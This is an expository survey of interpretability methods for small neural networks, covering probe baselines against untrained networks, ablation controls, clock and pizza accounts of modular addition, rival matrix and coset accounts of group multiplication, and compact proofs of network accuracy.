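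These percentages make the accounts look better than they are, and they are more useful for comparing accounts than for judging how complete one is. Only 26% of the sequences balance, so always predicting a 26% chance of balance gives a loss of 0.57. Shuffling the outputs gives a loss of 4.30, because the network's predictions are very confident and shuffling makes many of them wrong. On this scale, the constant guess would score 87%, about the same as the initial account. The most detailed account, with a loss of 1.22, does worse than the constant guess. It still gets 82% of the sequences right, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced", so it has captured something.

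Causal scrubbing can also miss errors when the right and wrong quantities are correlated, as in the confusion between neurons 6 and 7 in the 432-parameter network. One could not tell from the initial score of 88% that the count heads also attended to the first bracket.

Worse, a score can rise for a bad reason. Redwood's researchers described the horizon head's inputs position by position, and this account scored 77%. When they split each input into several pieces and swapped the pieces separately, the score rose to 84%. The head was responding to signals missing from the account, and mixing pieces from different sequences diluted those signals. The researchers considered the gain unjustified because the finer account also allows the pieces to be swapped together, which gives the lower score. They suggest letting an adversary choose the most damaging swaps that an account permits.

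### Plausible findings in untrained networks

The probes on untrained base-digit networks illustrate a wider problem. When many tests are run with a 5% threshold, about one in twenty succeeds by chance. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found spots in its brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because it had tested a great many spots without correcting for the number of tests.

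In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) got a similar result from BERT, a language model, with random weights. They ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews and tested whether various combinations of activations in each layer correlated with the review's sentiment. Some correlations were significant at the 5% level, and a simple probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

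A standard correction for multiple tests would remove the correlations but not necessarily the probe's success, which can be real without being a result of the network's training. Random weights scramble the words of a sentence but don't erase them, so a probe can still learn that a word like "awful" tends to occur in bad reviews. Méloux and colleagues regard such cases as harder because the score is well above chance but no higher than a random network's. They cite similar findings for several other methods, including some based on interventions, and attribute much of the problem to more than one explanation fitting the same evidence.

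Their remedy is to treat the untrained network as the baseline. The researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to n copies with fresh random weights, and counts how many copies score at least as well. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well) / (n + 1).

If 3 of 99 untrained copies match the trained network, p is 4/100, or 0.04. Twenty copies are enough to get p below 0.05 if none matches. When Méloux and colleagues applied this test to probes, some apparent discoveries disappeared and the remaining effects became much smaller.

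### Controls for probes and interventions

Probe scores should be compared with scores from untrained networks, but a higher score after training doesn't show that a network uses the quantity. In the base-digit networks, training closed 98% of the gap between the untrained and perfect scores for Bᴰ, yet the output positions take no information that depends on B from the probed position. Probes should also be tested on combinations absent from the data used to fit them, or a high score may only reflect memorization.

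Ablations need a comparison with random targets of the same size. Sharma and colleagues' comparison showed that removing two random directions from their bracket network usually does harm, which makes it more striking that removing the distance directions did none. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used this control on a language model with 9 billion parameters that was judging whether statements were true or false. They split the model's activations into thousands of features and ranked these both by their weight in a probe for truth and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. They also checked that the model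 still answered "true" or "false" every time, since we learn little about what a feature does from an ablation that produces gibberish.

When an intervention has no effect, researchers need evidence that it could have had one. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (Okamoto and Sarti, 2026) includes such a check in its study of how a 70-billion-parameter model represents the expertise of the person it is talking to. A probe read this expertise best at layer 8 of 80, with 79% accuracy where chance was 25%. The researchers then patched in activations from a conversation with a person of a different level of expertise. They measured how far a readout near the end of the model moved towards its value in that conversation, with 1 meaning it moved the full distance. Patching layer 8 gave 0.01, and patching layer 36 gave 0.86. When they patched and measured at the same layer, the result averaged 1.01, so the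 small effect at layer 8 wasn't due to a faulty patch. The study covers one model and 28 artificial conversations.

As the bracket networks show, even a sound null result needs repeating at other layers, with other measures of performance and in retrained networks.

Most of these controls would take very little computation on the 432-parameter network. For example, running the same probes on a hundred untrained copies would show how much of a correlation with the running maximum comes from simply passing the inputs through sixteen ReLU neurons. Méloux and colleagues also list random rotation of the activations as a baseline, which is particularly relevant to the eleven densely connected neurons. A rotation mixes the neurons but preserves the information in the group, so a linear probe on the whole group scores the same before and after. If the best correlation with a single neuron is also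 no higher than it is in rotated copies, the quantity belongs to the group, and there is no reason to assign it to that neuron.

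## Modular addition: a confirmed account that was later deepened

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. With p = 12, as on a clock, 9 + 7 gives 4. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons to do this for p = 113. The network trained on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. It soon memorised those, but began to answer the rest correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delay that researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues worked out the network's procedure from its weights and activations.

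### Adding numbers as angles

In this account, the network places the numbers evenly around a circle and adds their angles. On a dial with 12 numbers, each step is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 7 is at 210°. The angles add up to 480°, which is the same direction as 120°, the position of 4. Going around the circle discards multiples of 12, so the network doesn't need a separate step to find the remainder.

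The network stores each number as the cosine and sine of its angle. To add two angles in this form, it can use two identities:

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y

The cosine and sine are 0 and −1 for 9, and −0.87 and −0.5 for 7. The identities give −0.5 and 0.87, which are the cosine and sine of 120°. The network then scores each possible answer c by the cosine of the difference between this angle and c's angle. The right answer, 4, scores 1. Its neighbours 3 and 5 score 0.87, and 10, on the opposite side, scores −1.

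With a single circle, the right answer scores only slightly higher than its neighbours, by about 0.0015 for p = 113. The network therefore uses several circles with different frequencies. On a circle of frequency k, each step is k times as large, so the number n sits at an angle of n·k·360°/p. If we add a circle of frequency 5 to the 12-number dial, each step on the new circle is 150°, and the neighbours 3 and 5 score −0.87 on it. The two circles together give the right answer a score of 2 and every other answer at most 1. The trained network relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

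### What the checks found

Nanda and colleagues fitted each neuron's activation with sines and cosines of the two inputs, and products of these, all at a single frequency. For 433 of the 512 neurons, the fit explained more than 85% of the variation. The weights from each of these neurons to the scores contained almost only that neuron's frequency, so the neurons fell into groups by frequency. Ten weighted sums of the activations, two for each frequency, tracked the cosine and sine of the added angles, which explained 93% to 98% of the sums' variation.

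The ablations fitted the same picture. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the network's scores raised its loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Nanda and colleagues also made larger changes:

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons' activations with their fitted waves | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove everything except the key frequencies from the scores | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
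| Keep only the ten weighted sums of neurons | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove only the ten weighted sums | 5.27 |

Without the ten sums, the network did worse than it would have by treating all 113 answers as equally likely, which gives a loss of 4.73. The reductions in loss matter less than they might seem to, because the intact network was already almost perfect. But it is striking that removing more than 12,000 other components of the scores did no harm.

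Modular addition is the best-known case in which a readout and an ablation agreed. Researchers can read the added angles from the neurons, and the network fails without them and needs little else. However, the tests on the scores intervene after the network has finished computing, so they show what the scores consist of but not which steps produced them. Replacing the 433 neurons' activations intervenes earlier, but it substitutes a formula for each neuron's output, so it doesn't show how the neuron produced that output.

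Researchers can use probes and interventions to choose between two procedures they already have in mind. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, trained a one-layer transformer to compute (a² − b²) mod 113. The model could square the inputs and subtract, or it could multiply a + b by a − b. Their probes decoded the squares almost perfectly and the sum and difference hardly at all. One type of intervention also strongly supported the first procedure, another supported it weakly, and a third was uninformative. In a second experiment, each task used only two of three inputs. Linear probes didn't find the irrelevant quantity but more flexible ones did, so the result still depended on the choice of probe.

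### A different procedure in similar networks

A few months after the first account of modular addition, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported a rival procedure in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They trained transformers of two designs on addition modulo 59. One had standard attention, as in Nanda and colleagues' network. The other had constant attention, so it just added its representations of the two numbers before passing them to the neurons. They called the angle-adding procedure the clock, and found that the second design used a different procedure, which they called the pizza.

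The pizza procedure takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. For 9 and 7, at 270° and 210°, the midpoint lies at 240°. Doubling this angle gives 480°, which is equivalent to 120°, the position of the answer, 4. The numbers 1 and 3 also add up to 4, and their midpoint lies at 60°, on the same line through the centre. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one such line, and the region around it looks like two opposite slices of a pizza.

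The clock has to multiply one input by another, while the pizza needs only addition and absolute values, which ReLU neurons can provide because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). But the pizza procedure has a blind spot. The numbers 11 and 5 are directly opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. Pairs that are nearly opposite give a weak signal. This appears as an extra factor in the score:

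clock score = cos(ω(a + b − c))

pizza score = |cos(ω(a − b)/2)| · cos(ω(a + b − c))

Here ω is the angle of one step on the circle, and the extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the procedures apart:

| Test | Standard attention | Constant attention |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the score's sensitivity to each of the two inputs | 33% | 99% |
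| Distance irrelevance (near 0 if the right answer's score depends mainly on a − b) | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 100% | 91.4% |

With only one circle left, the constant-attention network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and its errors occurred at particular differences between a and b. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from each isolated circle, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

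Zhong and colleagues then trained networks with mixtures of constant and standard attention. As the share of standard attention rose, the learned procedure changed fairly sharply from pizza to clock, and this change came at a larger share in wider networks. Some networks may have used both procedures at once. Only 34% of the one-layer networks met the researchers' strict test for circular representations, so many may have used something else.

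The earlier frequency ablations could not show which procedure a network used, because both procedures rely on a few circles and combine their scores, so removing a circle can damage either. The tests supported the claims about what the network carries and uses, but not the claim about how it computes.

### A neuron group that computes an integral

Zhong and colleagues checked the neurons' output on every input and confirmed that the neurons double the midpoint's direction. In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues explained how the neurons do this. They studied a constant-attention network with p = 59 and 512 neurons, whose key frequencies were 12, 18, 21 and 22.

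With constant attention, each neuron treats a and b alike. Apart from an overall scale, a neuron in the group for one frequency receives

½[cos(ωa + φ) + cos(ωb + φ)] = cos(ω(a − b)/2) · cos(ω(a + b)/2 + φ).

The angle φ is the neuron's phase, which sets where its wave starts. The first factor on the right-hand side, which we call D, is the same for every neuron in the group, and the neurons differ only in phase.

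After the ReLU, each neuron raises or lowers the score of answer c in proportion to cos(ωc + 2φ). The output phase is twice the input phase, a pattern that Yip and colleagues found in the trained weights. Writing s for ω(a + b)/2, half the added angle, the group's total contribution to the score of c is

|D| · Σ vᵢ · ReLU(±cos(s + φᵢ)) · cos(ωc + 2φᵢ),

where the sum runs over the neurons, vᵢ is the strength of neuron i, and the sign is that of D.

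This sum resembles a standard way of estimating the area under a curve, which is to cover it with narrow rectangles and add up their areas. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. Its phase determines where on the curve the rectangle stands and hence its height, and its strength determines the width. With enough neurons around the circle, the sum approaches the integral

∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) · cos(ωc + 2φ) dφ, taken over a full turn.

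We can work this out in five steps, taking D to be positive.

1. Replace s + φ with a new angle θ. The second cosine becomes cos(2θ + ωc − 2s). The integral still covers a full turn, so it doesn't matter where it starts.
2. Drop the half of the circle where cos θ is negative, because the ReLU makes it zero. This leaves θ from −90° to 90°.
3. Split the second cosine into cos 2θ · cos(ωc − 2s) − sin 2θ · sin(ωc − 2s). The part with sin 2θ cancels, because its values at θ and −θ are equal and opposite.
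4. Integrate what remains. The area under cos θ · cos 2θ from −90° to 90° is 2/3, so the result is ⅔ cos(ωc − 2s).
5. Substitute 2s = ω(a + b). The group's output is ⅔ cos(ω(a + b − c)), multiplied by |D|.

This is the pizza score. Only the absolute value of D appears because, when D is negative, the neurons on the other half of the circle become active instead. They are half a turn away in input phase but a full turn away in output phase, so the result is the same.

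The derivation also shows why the ReLU is necessary. Without it, the integral would cover the whole circle, and its positive and negative parts would cancel for every c. The ReLU sets the outputs of half the neurons to zero, which produces the doubled angle.

### The same group with five neurons

We can see this in a made-up group of five neurons on the 12-number dial. Their phases are 0°, 72°, 144°, 216° and 288°, and their strengths are equal. For 9 + 7, s is 240° and D is cos 30° = 0.87.

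| Phase | Input | Activation | Answer it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | −0.43 | 0 | – |
| 72° | 0.58 | 0.58 | 7 |
| 144° | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2 |
| 216° | −0.09 | 0 | – |
| 288° | −0.85 | 0 | – |

Neither active neuron favours 4, but their combined scores are 0.47 for 4, 0.41 for 3, 0.40 for 5, and lower for every other number. The integral predicts 0.46 for 4 and 0.40 for both neighbours, so even five rectangles approximate it fairly well. The group gives the right answer to every question on this dial except those with two numbers opposite each other.

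An ablation of one neuron would be hard to interpret. Zeroing the neuron with phase 144° changes the answer to 9 + 7 from 4 to 7, but zeroing the one with phase 0° leaves it at 4. All five neurons do the same job at different phases, but these results could suggest that each handles certain questions. In a larger group, removing one neuron hardly matters. With 128 evenly spaced neurons, a quarter of the total in Yip and colleagues' network, removing one would turn the group's answer by at most about 3°. Neighbouring answers are 6° apart when p = 59, and the other frequencies would still be intact.

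In this account, the neurons double an angle as a group, and each one contributes only a phase and a strength. The four neurons in the earlier dial example also shared a pointer, but they only stored it, while this group turns one pointer into another.

### How closely the trained network fits

For most neurons in the main network that Yip and colleagues studied, the largest frequency explained more than 96% of the variation in the input and more than 98% of the variation in the output weights. In the frequency-12 group, doubling the input phase predicted the output phase with an R² above 0.99. The error of the rectangle sum, averaged over questions, was between 3% and 5% of the integral for each of the four frequencies.

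The phases are less regular than in the five-neuron example. In the frequency-12 group, the gaps between neighbouring phases averaged 0.054 radians with a standard deviation of 0.049, which is about as uneven as if the phases were scattered at random. But by a rough calculation, a group of the same size with random phases and equal strengths would have an error of about 25%. The trained network is much more accurate, so its phases and strengths must compensate for each other's irregularities. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes such a balance, in which symmetries among the phases cancel the noise from individual neurons.

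Yip and colleagues also used the weights alone to calculate an upper limit on the error. The curve's slope never exceeds 2, so a narrow rectangle can only have a small error. Their limits were between 48% and 70% of the integral, which is low enough to show that the neurons approximate it but more than ten times the actual error. They think the actual error is lower because errors in neighbouring rectangles partly cancel, an effect they could not calculate efficiently. So even this account is incomplete by ARC's standard of predicting performance from the weights.

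The account held for most of the 151 networks that Yip and colleagues trained from different random starts. In 100 of them, every neuron's main input frequency matched its main output frequency, and fewer than ten neurons failed to match in another 27. In the 100 networks with a full match, 82% of the frequency groups had errors that were all below 0.1.

### A small second frequency covers the blind spot

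The pizza formula fitted the network's full scores less well than expected, with an R² of 0.86 compared with 0.98 for the clock formula. Yip and colleagues found the reason by splitting the ReLU into two halves, ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2. The scores produced by the |x|/2 half fitted the pizza formula with an R² of 0.99 and the clock formula with only 0.85. The x/2 half, which contributes zero to the integral, moved the full scores closer to the clock formula.

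It could do so because most neurons' inputs also carried a weak wave at twice their main frequency. On the 12-number dial, doubling the angles of the opposite numbers 11 and 5 puts both at 300°. This is exactly opposite 120°, the position of their answer, 4, so subtracting the second wave raises the score of 4. For 8 + 8, which also gives 4, subtracting the second wave lowers that score, but the main signal is at full strength.

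Zhong and colleagues had noticed these doubled circles but thought they contributed little to the final predictions. In Yip and colleagues' network, the doubled circles made the scores depend much less on the distance between the two inputs. This reduced dependence also weakens one of the original checks. Nanda and colleagues found that the clock formula explained 95% of the variation in their network's scores. The same formula explained 98% in a network whose neurons carry out the pizza procedure.

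### One algorithm or two?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the two procedures are versions of one algorithm. The researchers compared clock and pizza transformers with plain networks that have no attention. In all of them, the inputs to most first-layer neurons were well approximated by the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b with the same frequency. Nanda and colleagues had described neurons using products of waves, but they had fitted activations after the ReLU, which can produce products when applied to a sum of waves.

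The common algorithm that McCracken and colleagues propose resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, 4 is the only whole number below 12 that leaves 1 when divided by 3 and 0 when divided by 4. In the network, each frequency likewise narrows down the answer, but it raises some answers' scores more than others instead of ruling answers out, and the right answer is the one that scores high at every frequency. McCracken and colleagues prove that a number of frequencies proportional to the logarithm of p is enough for the right answer to score well above the rest, and the number of frequencies in the trained networks grew at about that rate.

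Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, tested the claim on whole groups of neurons. They took all the neurons of one frequency and looked at the shape their inputs formed across all questions. The shape would be a circle if attention added the angles before the neurons, as in a clock, and a filled disc if attention only added the two representations, as in a pizza. They tested one clock and one pizza network released by Zhong and colleagues. Both gave discs, with more than 99% of the variation in two dimensions. They conclude that the clock, as originally described, is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally.

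This is good evidence that attention was not multiplying in that clock network. Whether the networks therefore share an algorithm depends on how detailed a description has to be. They can have the same kind of neuron inputs and still differ in later steps or in how attention responds to each number. Zhong and colleagues measured large differences in sensitivity to the inputs. The general template also leaves out much of what Yip and colleagues explained. McCracken and colleagues say they don't know how many neurons each frequency needs, or why adding layers or trainable number representations makes networks learn far fewer frequencies.

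*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) raises a related gap: ablations show that the frequencies matter to a trained network, but not why training should produce them.

### Could the eleven neurons have an account like this?

The integral depends on several features of modular addition, most importantly its symmetry. Adding 1 to either input always moves the answer one step around the circle, so every answer stands in the same relation to the inputs, and different neurons can perform the same computation at slightly different phases. The network also has many of these near-copies, about 116 in the frequency-12 group.

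The eleven densely connected neurons in the 432-parameter network share little of this structure. Their task also has a symmetry, since rearranging the ten numbers rearranges the answer in the same way. But the network reads the numbers in order, so the first number goes through more later processing than the last, and no rotation turns one position into the other. The closest resemblance is the spiral that Keane reported, in which the direction of the hidden state encodes position. The spiral is a property of the whole hidden state, though, and nobody has shown that each neuron has a phase on it.

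Eleven neurons might be enough for a sum of this kind, as the five-neuron example suggests, but only if their phases and strengths were well balanced. With so few neurons, the peculiarities of each would have a large effect. A more serious difference is that the eleven neurons feed one another at each of ten steps, while the neurons of a group in Yip and colleagues' network act once, in parallel, with no connections among them. An account of the eleven neurons would therefore have to explain how the group's shared quantity persists through every update.

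Researchers studying modular addition also knew which waves to look for. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows how much this can matter. Networks that multiply modulo a prime had seemed to use nearly all frequencies, and researchers had taken this as a sign of a less interpretable procedure. The paper attributes the apparent density to ordering the numbers by size. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 before they repeat. In this order, multiplying numbers corresponds to adding their positions. Counting from 0, the numbers 2 and 6 are at positions 2 and 3, which add to 5. Their product, 12, leaves a remainder of 5, which is at position 5. With the numbers ordered this way, the network's representations used few frequencies and its neurons fell into clear groups.

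The eleven neurons might also look simpler in a suitable description, but nobody has found one. A researcher could search for one by training much wider networks on the second-largest task and looking for families of neurons whose weights change smoothly from one neuron to the next. If such families existed, the researcher could check whether the eleven neurons were a sparse sample of them. The eleven neurons alone would be weak evidence of a smooth family, since a flexible curve can pass close to eleven points by chance.

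## Group multiplication: two rival accounts of the same kind of network

Modular addition is an example of a group, which is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them to get an element of the set. One element changes nothing when combined with another, every element has an inverse that undoes it, and the way three or more elements are grouped doesn't affect the result. The ways to rearrange a row of objects also form a group. Two teams trained the same kind of network to combine rearrangements and published conflicting accounts of how it does so.

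### Combining rearrangements

If four objects are in the order 1234, swapping the first and third gives 3214, and reversing the row then gives 4123. Together, the two steps make a single rearrangement that turns 1234 into 4123. Doing them in the opposite order gives 2341, so order matters, unlike in addition.

Five objects have 120 rearrangements, which makes 14,400 ordered pairs. The network receives a pair and must pick the combined rearrangement from the 120 answers. It has one layer of 128 ReLU neurons. Each neuron adds a number that depends only on the first rearrangement to a number that depends only on the second, and applies ReLU. Its activation raises or lowers the score of each answer. Three lists of 120 numbers, one for each of the two inputs and one for the answers, describe a neuron completely.

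### The matrix account

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network converts rearrangements into matrices, which here are square tables of numbers. A 5 × 5 matrix with a single 1 in each row and column can record where each object goes, and multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix for the combined rearrangement. A set of matrices with this property is a representation of the group. Rearranging five numbers never changes their average, so the rest of the information fits in 4 × 4 matrices, which form the "standard" representation. The "sign" representation is a single number, +1 for rearrangements made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the others.

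On this account, the network looks up the matrices for both inputs and multiplies them in its ReLU layer. It then tests each candidate answer by multiplying the result by the matrix that undoes the candidate and adding up the diagonal entries. For the 5 × 5 matrices, this sum (the trace) is the number of objects that end up where they started. It is 5 for the right answer and at most 3 for any other. For the standard representation, every trace is lower by 1.

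The evidence resembled that for modular addition. In the network Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, the standard and sign traces explained 84.8% of the variation in the scores. The input weights fitted these two representations almost perfectly. Seven neurons encoded only the sign representation, 119 encoded only the standard representation, and two never fired. A linear readout of the activations recovered the matrix of the combined rearrangement almost exactly.

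Removing the part of the activations that tracked this combined standard matrix raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is higher than the 4.79 that would result from treating all 120 answers as equally likely. Removing the parts that tracked either input's matrix alone made no difference. Chughtai and colleagues reported similar results for seven groups, in transformers as well as plain networks. They worked out how ReLU neurons can multiply two signs, but not how these neurons would multiply two 4 × 4 matrices.

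### The coset account

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained 128 networks of the same design on rearrangements of five objects and 100 on rearrangements of six. They noticed that the number a neuron receives from a rearrangement usually takes only a few different values. For example, it may depend only on where the rearrangement sends the object in place 5. Of the 120 rearrangements of five objects, 24 leave that object where it is. These form a subgroup, a smaller group within the full one. Another 24 send the object to place 1, another 24 to place 2, and so on. These five sets of 24 are the subgroup's cosets.

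A neuron can use cosets to check whether the object in place 5 ends up in place 1. The first rearrangement moves this object to some middle place p, and the second fills place 1 from some middle place q. The object ends up in place 1 only if p and q are the same. In an example from Stander and colleagues, the neuron receives 2p − 6 from the first rearrangement and 6 − 2q from the second, for a total of 2(p − q). If the neuron fires, the object has not gone to place 1, and the neuron lowers the scores of answers that send it there relative to the rest. The neuron does not fire when p equals q, but it also does not fire when p is smaller than q, so other neurons have to cover the cases where p is smaller. The 25 combinations of starting and final places together identify any rearrangement.

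To find such neurons, Stander and colleagues compared each neuron's variation within cosets with its total variation for every subgroup, of which there are 156 for five objects and 1,455 for six. More than 99.2% of neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and for most, the variation within cosets was less than a millionth of the total. Removing the neurons that failed this test left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-object networks and lowered it to 99% and 98% in the other two.

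### Why the first tests fit both accounts

The accounts disagree about what the ReLU layer does. On the matrix account, it multiplies two matrices. On the coset account, each neuron checks whether the answer belongs to a particular coset, without multiplying matrices. The accounts agree only about the sign neurons, because a sign is a 1 × 1 matrix and the even rearrangements form a subgroup.

Yet the two procedures can produce the same scores. Suppose a network gives each candidate one point for every object that the candidate sends to the same place as the right answer does. The score is then the number of cosets that the candidate and the right answer share. It is also the number of objects that return to their starting places after we apply the right answer and then undo the candidate, which is the trace of the 5 × 5 matrix for that combined permutation. We therefore can't conclude from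 a close match between scores and traces that the network multiplied matrices.

The other evidence has the same weakness. A quantity that depends only on where a permutation sends one object is always a constant plus a part that fits the standard representation, so the weights of coset neurons fit it too. The successful readout was also to be expected, because a linear probe can recover the combined matrix from any network whose scores are standard traces. In such a network, each entry of the matrix is a weighted sum of the 120 scores, which are themselves weighted sums of activations. Ablating the corresponding part of the activations destroys the scores, however the network produced them.

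Chughtai and colleagues' own measurements contain a hint that favours cosets. They split the variation in the standard neurons' activations into four parts. For a coset neuron that receives 2(p − q), we can calculate the same split exactly:

| What the activation tracks | Measured average | Calculated for the coset neuron |
|---|---|---|
| One input's matrix | 39.6% | 38.8% |
| The other input's matrix | 37.1% | 38.8% |
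| The combined matrix | 11.3% | 11.8% |
| None of these | 12.1% | 10.6% |

Chughtai and colleagues suggested that the unexplained 12% was a by-product of multiplying with a single ReLU. A coset neuron, which doesn't multiply any matrices, leaves about as much unexplained. This match depends on the evenly spaced values in the example, so it is only suggestive.

Stander and colleagues found no sign of matrix multiplication beyond the sign neurons, and they list several findings that the matrix account doesn't predict. The most direct is that neurons take so few values. Another is that the weights from neurons to answers had an average correlation of 81.4% between neurons for the same coset, but about zero between neurons whose subgroups were only of the same type, even though such neurons often use the same representation.

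### Interventions that could not settle it

Stander and colleagues also tested the coset account by changing their networks. For example, a coset neuron's two inputs must cancel when p equals q, so reversing the sign of one should ruin the network's performance, while reversing both should not affect it. The results were as they expected.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated the interventions on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups except itself and the one containing only zero, so the networks can't be using the coset procedure. The interventions had similar effects anyway:

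| Change | Accuracy, five objects | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the two sets of input weights | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with an average of +1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

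The sharp drop in loss in the absolute-value test, which had seemed especially strong evidence, follows from the fact that ReLU(x) is x/2 + |x|/2. In both kinds of network, the x/2 term contributes little or nothing to the choice of answer. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value roughly doubles the useful term, so an already accurate network becomes more confident. The success of the interventions therefore gives the coset account only weak support, although failure would have counted heavily against it.

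### How the neurons fit together

Wu and colleagues found that both accounts described individual neurons correctly, since each neuron fits a single representation and also takes constant values on cosets. But neither account explained how the neurons combine. The coset account doesn't specify which values a neuron should assign to its cosets, and poorly chosen values could cancel when they shouldn't. It also leaves out the answers' biases, which turned out to be large.

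In the simplest case, the missing structure is a set of five numbers, one for each middle place, that all the neurons share. There is at least one neuron for every combination of starting and final places, and each combination has equal influence on the scores. We can see why this works by returning to the example with four objects and using p − q as the input to each neuron. The first step swaps places 1 and 3, the second reverses the row, and the right answer is 4123. The wrong answer 2341 loses points as follows:

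| Object | Middle place after the first step (p) | Final place in 2341 | Middle place from which the second step fills it (q) | Points lost, ReLU(p − q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The right answer loses nothing because p equals q for every object. For any candidate, the differences p − q add up to zero, because each middle place appears once as p and once as q. A wrong answer has some nonzero differences, so at least one must be positive. ReLU sets negative differences to zero but keeps positive ones, so every wrong answer loses points. This argument fails if different neurons use different numbers for the middle places, or if some combinations are missing.

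The shared structure also makes all questions equally hard, because the 120 scores are the same for every pair of rearrangements and only their assignment to answers changes.

Other representations work in the same way, but the rearrangements shuffle a set of items other than the five objects. This explains a puzzling result from Chughtai and colleagues' work, in which networks learned the standard representation much more often than another one that also uses 4 × 4 matrices. The standard one needs only 5 items, and so 5² = 25 neurons, while the other needs at least 10 items and 100 neurons.

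### Turning an account into a proof

To test their account, Wu and colleagues used a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). The researcher writes a program that takes a network's weights and an account of the network, and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The bound must hold even if the account is wrong, so a false account can make the bound low but never higher than the true accuracy. A record of the program's run is a mathematical proof that the network reaches at least that accuracy.

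Two such programs need no account of how the network works. One returns 0%, a guarantee that always holds but is useless. The other runs the network on every possible input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes the longest. A good account should allow a program to guarantee nearly the true accuracy with much less computation. Gross and colleagues call the result a compact proof.

They tried this on 151 small transformers that find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. According to their account, the network pays more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. These are the average results for four of their 102 proof strategies:

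| Method | Calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | about 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% (exact) |
| Split the network into three paths and check a much smaller set of sequences | about 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use the whole account | about 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Use the whole account, with a cruder way of combining its parts | about 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second method takes about four million times less work than the first and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The third takes sixteen times less work than the second but lowers the guarantee much more. Gross and colleagues also found that, among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be better for networks that fitted the account more closely.

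They describe a proof as a "pessimal" ablation. Zero or mean ablation replaces the unexplained part of a network with a fixed value, while a proof has to hold even if that part takes the most harmful value. A proof also covers every input, so a successful proof is stronger evidence than a successful ablation.

### The bounds for rearrangements

Wu and colleagues' program has four steps.

1. Build an idealised network that follows the account exactly and is as close as possible to the trained one.
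2. Find the idealised network's margin, which is the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer. The margin is the same for every question, so one run is enough.
3. For each question, calculate an upper limit on how much the differences between the two networks could reduce this lead.
4. Count the questions for which the margin exceeds the limit. The trained network must answer all of these correctly.

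Wu and colleagues applied it to 100 networks trained on five objects. The program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking all 14,400 questions. This is only about three times faster, but the advantage should grow with the size of the group, because the program's work increases with the square of the number of elements, while the work of checking every question increases with the cube. These times exclude the search for each neuron's place in the account. Wu and colleagues ran this search several times per network and kept the best result, which is legitimate because a wrong description can't make the guaranteed accuracy too high.

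The average guarantee over all 100 networks was 50.4%, because the program returned nearly 100% for about half of them and 0% for most of the rest. When Wu and colleagues inspected the failures, they found 45 networks that didn't fit the account. In some, the neurons didn't share the same numbers for the middle places, and these networks tended to have a higher loss. In others, some of the required combinations were missing. The average guarantee for the 55 networks without either fault was 91.7%.

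These failures are the best argument for the method. All 100 networks had the properties the two earlier teams reported, so every one would have passed a check for those properties. Wu and colleagues learned that their account didn't cover some networks only because the proofs failed. The account did no better on other groups, where 48% of networks departed from it for the rearrangements of four objects and 78% for the even rearrangements of five.

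### What a failed proof shows

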